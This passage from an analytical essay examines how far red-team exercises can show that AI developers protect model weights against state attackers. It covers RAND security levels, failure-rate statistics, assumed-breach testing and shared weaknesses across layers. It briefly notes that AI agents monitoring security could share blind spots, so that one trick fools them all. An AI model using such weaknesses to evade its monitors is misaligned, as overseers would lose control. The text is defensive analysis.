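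A better model's release is therefore a good reason to test again, and the automated part of an attack can be cheap to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network cost $168, according to Help Net Security. If the testers record which model they used, how much compute it had and where it started, a developer can repeat the attack with each stronger model.

A rule that requires retesting only when a model has a new product name would miss some improvements. After its first round of testing, AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview. This version completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A better trigger for retesting would be a large gain on an agreed hacking test, whatever the company calls the model.

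AI developers can use their own models before anyone else, so a developer could attack its own defences with a new model and fix the weaknesses it finds before release. This head start would help against criminals who have to wait for the release, but less against a state that has its own models or has already stolen the developer's.

Some test results stay valid longer than others. A device that physically limits outgoing data should work just as well against a better hacking model, provided nobody can change its settings remotely. The company would need to retest it after replacing it, raising the limit or training a smaller model. A test of a building's guards may stay useful until the staff or layout changes. Software tests go out of date fastest, because the software changes often and attackers' tools keep improving.

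## What surviving a test shows about resistance to a top state

RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers, than for SL4, where it "can likely thwart" them. Both definitions cover only "most" operations, so a system can meet either one and still have its weights stolen.

RAND put no number on "likely" or "most". Suppose a developer's defences stop 70 per cent of OC4 operations, and ten such operations target the company in a year. If each operation independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, the figure is about 40 per cent. Ten is a guess, but the top powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a leading AI company is an obvious target.

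To claim protection against a top state, a developer needs evidence that each attack has a very small chance of success. A record of failed staged attacks provides some of that evidence, but less than most people would expect.

### Levels built from expert opinion

RAND set its security levels by interviewing experts and looking for a real case of each attack route, without attacking any systems itself. It interviewed 32 experts, according to the methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers found real cases for the vast majority of the attack routes.

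The experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each route. The researchers asked them to correct draft scores and held workshops where they could argue face to face. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND described each published score as a "center of mass" of opinion. It overruled an expert only when known facts contradicted the claim, for example if someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

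The researchers used these scores to help decide which protections belong to which level. They put each measure against a particular route into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route, then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation. So the claim that a company with all the SL4 measures would stop an OC4 operation relies on these experts' judgement.

The experts largely accepted the lists of security measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about whether the whole approach could work. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

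The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic. Some thought that limiting how fast data can leave a system was cheap and very effective, while others thought it was useless and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Even when they agreed that a measure belonged on a list, they often disagreed about its importance.

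Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level operations they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that anyone who relied on detected attacks would underestimate what states can do.

Tests by hired firms would not settle the dispute either. An expert who thinks SL3 is enough would expect a well-protected company to keep a hired firm out. An expert who thinks nothing can stop an OC5 operation might expect the same, because a hired firm is much weaker than a top state. The two experts would predict different results only if the testers had something close to a state's means.

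### How many failed attacks it takes

If the testers imitate the state perfectly, each attack is independent of the others, and the company never changes, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one attack succeeds. A company that loses to one attack in four would survive a year of quarterly tests about 32 per cent of the time (0.75^4 ≈ 0.32). Even under these generous assumptions, one clean year is weak evidence that a company can resist a top state.

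Statisticians use the same formula in reverse to find the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate after n attacks in a row have failed. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, at least one of the n attacks would have succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Failed attacks in a row | Time needed at one per quarter | 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
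| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 29 | Just over 7 years | Just under 10% |
| 59 | Nearly 15 years | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Nearly 75 years | Just under 1% |

Half of all attacks could still succeed against a company that passed every one of the quarterly exercises Nevo proposed for IFP for a year. Running 59 tests would take 177 years at the three-year interval the EU sets for banks.

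The bottom row is a realistic case. A developer that faces ten serious operations a year and wants to keep the yearly chance of a theft below 10 per cent must hold each operation's chance of success to about 1 per cent. No developer could run enough full test attacks to demonstrate a rate that low.

Pooling results across companies would be faster, since five developers running four tests each per year would reach 59 tests in about three years. But the pooled result would describe the average developer, and a thief can target the weakest one.

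A company learns much more from a successful attack than from a failed one, because a success identifies a route that the company can close. The effect on the statistics is smaller, as one success in 12 attempts, instead of none, raises the upper bound from 22 to about 34 per cent. Strictly speaking, the count should start again after the repair, because the testers are then attacking a different system.

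This method ignores other evidence about a company, such as the quality of its engineers and the design of its data centre. Someone who already has good reason to think the defences are strong needs fewer tests to be convinced. Relying on such evidence is reasonable for SL2 or SL3, where experts broadly agree about what works. For SL5, experts' starting opinions range from confidence to deep pessimism, so the conclusion would depend mostly on which expert a regulator asked.

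### Why real tests are worth less than the arithmetic suggests

The table's assumptions all favour the defender. No company stays the same for 15 years, and attackers' tools improve so fast that a test passed three years ago may be weak evidence of security now.

Real tests also aren't independent. If the same firm returns every quarter, it brings the same habits and gaps. A team that cannot plant an agent among the staff learns nothing about planted agents, whether it attacks four or 59 times. RAND's experts thought no attacker below OC4 could use eight or nine of the 38 routes. If the testers have only a criminal gang's skills, the upper bound for those routes stays at 100 per cent however many tests the company survives. Changing firms would help a little, but firms hire from the same pool of people and use many of the same tools.

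Ten testers working for three months also supply only 2.5 person-years of effort, compared with 3,000 for a three-year OC5 operation. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), companies can generally buy tests that match OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, though often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5.

That admission deserves some weight. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests to AI developers and governments, so they had little commercial reason to play down what such firms can do. They do have a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations, which include new standards for elite red teams. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for bias. The paper is not fully independent support for RAND's earlier work, though, because Nevo and Dan Lahav, a founder of Irregular, co-wrote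 both.

If testers spend $1 million without reaching the weights, that does not establish what an attack would cost a state. RAND warned against this kind of reasoning. Developing or buying a way into the Chrome browser might be estimated to cost $500,000, but a state may already have one and can use it many times, so the extra cost of using it against one more company could be very small.

States also have sources of software flaws that no hired firm could lawfully use. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. A strong attacker could also break into the channels people use to report flaws to software companies and get a steady supply of new ones.

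Testers can copy only the methods they know about, and there is reason to think they are missing a lot. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of the non-profit Palisade Research, who once worked on security at Anthropic, pointed out that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of attacks.

A failed attack may have been a near miss. Testers sometimes find a weakness but run out of time to exploit it, while a state with two more years would keep going and might succeed. Gekker and colleagues wanted testing standards to specify what happens to weaknesses that testers find but do not exploit. In the table, such a test should not count as a clean failure of the attack.

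### Giving the testers a head start

In his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo agreed that a weak test can be worse than useless. He said the security field has no good way to show from first principles that a system is secure. A checklist isn't enough either, because one badly written line of code can undermine everything else. He said one of the best options is to let a talented team try to take the weights. But he warned that it is easy to run a test that only makes a company feel good, such as giving someone 30 minutes to hack it and concluding that it is safe for the next five years.

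He wanted the team to have plenty of time and money, and skills beyond hacking, including physical break-ins and dealing with people. The company's security staff should not receive reports of the team's activity, since defenders who know testers are coming will probably catch them. He also thought testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed, which is unusual.

The wrong incentives for testers can also make a company seem better at detecting intruders than it is. Nevo had heard companies say that their red team always gets in but that they always detect it. He argued that testers judged only on getting in have no reason to hide, so the company learns little about whether it would notice a real spy. He added that a company has to use outside testers if it wants the public or the government to rely on the result.

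Nevo accepted that nobody can match the resources of the strongest attackers, so he proposed a form of assumed breach. The testers might start with the logins that a capable attacker could be expected to obtain. They might also receive a description of the security system (white-box testing), which saves months of work, and a few "zero-day" cards. When a tester reaches a machine that is too hard to break into, the tester plays a card and the company treats the machine as compromised.

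The company must then accept the outcome. If the testers reach the weights using three cards, the company cannot object that a real attacker wouldn't have had them, because it handed out the cards to represent what a real attacker would have.

Giving testers inside access at the start is a good answer to the problem of effort, because a company can grant in an afternoon permissions that a state might need years to obtain. It also lets a company combine test results with other estimates. RAND's experts gave top attackers a more than 80 per cent chance of success with social engineering against an ordinary technology company. If testers who start with an employee's login reach the weights in four attempts out of ten, a state that tricks an employee out of a similar login might succeed about a third of the time, since 0.8 × 0.4 is 0.32.

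But the company still needs just as many tests. If testers with a login fail twelve times, the upper bound on the success rate of attackers with a login is 22 per cent, as in the table.

Deciding how many cards to give testers is harder. Nevo thought China might hold dozens or hundreds of zero-days. A tester with three cards would struggle against a system with eight independent layers, while one with 20 would probably win. The number of cards therefore determines much of the result, and choosing it depends on what a top state can do, which RAND's experts disagreed about. A company choosing its own number would be tempted to keep it low.

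If a test report gives only a pass or fail, readers have to accept the company's guess about how many cards a state has. The report can avoid this by stating how many cards the testers needed. A result such as "The testers reached the weights with five cards but not with four" is useful both to a reader who thinks a state has three cards and to one who thinks it has 30.

Someone else could also set the starting conditions. Gekker and colleagues suggested that an OC5 test should give the team insider logins, the network access a zero-day would provide, entry to the buildings and knowledge of the system's design, all based on realistic intelligence about foreign attackers. They wrote that no general standard for such tests existed. The leaders they consulted ranked writing a standard second for cost-effectiveness among all the proposed projects, but it did not make the list of the ten most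 important. These rankings make sense if a standard is cheap to write but does little without testers who can meet it.

### Testing layer by layer

A company could also test the eight independent layers on RAND's SL5 list one at a time. For each layer, the testers would start past the other seven and try to get through it.

In theory, testing each layer separately gives a much lower upper bound on an attacker's chance of success than testing the whole system. Suppose each of eight layers survives four attacks, for 32 tests in total. The upper bound on each layer's failure rate is then about 53 per cent. If the layers really are independent, an attacker's chance of getting through all eight is at most 0.53^8, or about 0.6 per cent. If the whole system survived the same number of tests, the upper bound would be about 9 per cent.

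The improvement comes from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose five administrators can each change the settings of all eight layers, and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one's loyalty, the figure Nevo used for trusted staff. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. That person could open every layer, so the overall risk rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10 per cent. Testing each layer another 20 times would barely reduce that risk.

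Hardware can create the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues noted that a security feature of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, meant to keep the chip's memory separate from the rest of the computer, depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could undo the protection on the Nvidia chip. They also warned about "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines several individually permitted operations to smuggle data out. Testers who check each operation separately would miss these attacks.

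AI agents could become another shared weakness. Gekker and colleagues argued that agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, so one agent is a poor check on another. If a company uses AI agents to monitor several layers of security, a trick that fools one agent might also fool the others.

A company can make its layers of defense less alike. The SL5 Standard calls for connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, bought from different suppliers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". An attacker who has corrupted one supplier still has to defeat the other. The standard's physical limit on outgoing data should likewise hold even if an attacker controls all the software behind it.

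Adding layers of security doesn't help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less secure machine. Tests of separate layers would miss such a copy, so testers also need to be free to search the whole company.

Some layers could be formally verified, which means mathematically proving that software or hardware has a stated property, for example that a machine can never send out more than a set amount of data. A test tries a limited number of attacks, while a proof covers every input that its description of the system allows. RAND included formal verification of key hardware components in its SL5 list, and Gekker and colleagues thought AI coding tools might make such proofs cheap enough for much wider use. However, a proof about a device does not protect against a technician replacing it with a different one.

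Testers could be more useful if they looked for what the layers have in common. The company could give them one administrator's account, or control of one supplier's component, and see how many of the eight layers they can then open. If they can open six, the company has only two or three independent layers, even if its documents list eight. This takes one exercise and doesn't depend on a long run of failures.

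### Sceptics of the whole project

Some critics think this level of protection is unattainable because no set of measures could keep a file in daily use safe from a top-priority state operation for as long as two years. They also think companies would never accept the necessary measures, because cutting the weights off from outside networks and buying only from fully trusted suppliers would make it very hard to run an AI business. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent, in which case a good test result would make matters worse by appearing to confirm that claim.

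RAND found some of the same doubts among its own experts. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. The doubts also have some historical support. According to the *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* talk, China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies involved in the project and using them to reach others. The US government had strong reasons to protect those plans and had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property.

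If the critics are right, the effort should go into limiting the damage after a theft. They also doubt that companies will do this, because a company would first have to admit that its defences will probably fail.

The Palisade speaker agreed that the most advanced states can get into almost any target, but drew a different conclusion. Such attacks are expensive, and each use of a zero-day risks revealing it, so states have to choose their targets carefully. Better defences make attacks more expensive still. Thiergart argued similarly in her 2025 talk that even if the companies cannot reach SL5 in time, they can make attacks much more expensive.

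Both arguments make ordinary tests more valuable than the table suggests. A developer that keeps out good hired testers has some evidence that a state would need to use something scarce, such as an unknown flaw or a well-placed agent, instead of a stolen password. This does not show that the developer could resist a top state, but it could be enough to deter one with many other targets. It is less reassuring against a state that wants the weights badly enough, which is the kind of attacker SL5 is about.

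### What anyone has published

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have published the results of a state-level test attack on the systems that hold a frontier developer's weights. Such tests may have happened in secret, since neither the agency nor the company involved would have much reason to announce them.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed government-led red teaming of AI companies as a future project, along with research on whether security assessments work. They wanted researchers to check whether different assessors reach the same conclusion about the same company, and whether companies with good results suffer fewer incidents. Without such studies, nobody can tell how closely good results track real safety.

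A month earlier, *AI Integrity* (2026) had recommended that the US government pay for regular exercises in which expert teams try to tamper with models at frontier companies. Participation could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts and those the government designates as critical infrastructure. The proposal concerns sabotage more than theft, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about how to test attacks that poison a model's original training data.

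Two programmes reported in 2026 are not state-level tests of developers, though they could be mistaken for them. One is the voluntary US scheme for testing models' hacking ability. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), developers may give officials early access to a model for up to 30 days.

In the other programme, Anthropic worked with US intelligence agencies to test the government's defences. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the company's Mythos model identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the head of the NSA had told him the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The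 NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

Even the official's more cautious version matters for SL5, because RAND's list for that level includes protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret information. If a model can quickly find flaws in systems built to such rules, a developer that follows them still needs testers to look for remaining flaws. The report gives no details of how serious the weaknesses were, so it is hard to conclude more from it.

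Public estimates of developers' security levels are informal and mostly old. In February 2024, the head of Palisade Research gave an "informed guess" that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart gave a similar estimate in May 2025, adding that a few of the most advanced labs might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. She noted that none of this was public. Both speakers knew people inside the companies, so their guesses are better than an outsider's, but neither described a test that supported them.

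RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, set out 262 controls for reaching SL3, which RAND thought companies could put in place within six to 12 months. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considered highly feasible. The report does not establish which companies had already reached SL3, but its publication suggests that RAND saw a need for practical help at that level more than two years after its original study.

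SL3 is also the highest level for which a developer can readily buy a realistic test, since hired teams can match most of what an OC3 attacker does. A company could hire several firms to run such tests, give each team an employee's login, and publish how many teams reached the weights, how long each team had, and whether anyone noticed them. Outsiders could check the company's claim against that record, which they cannot do with any of the estimates above.
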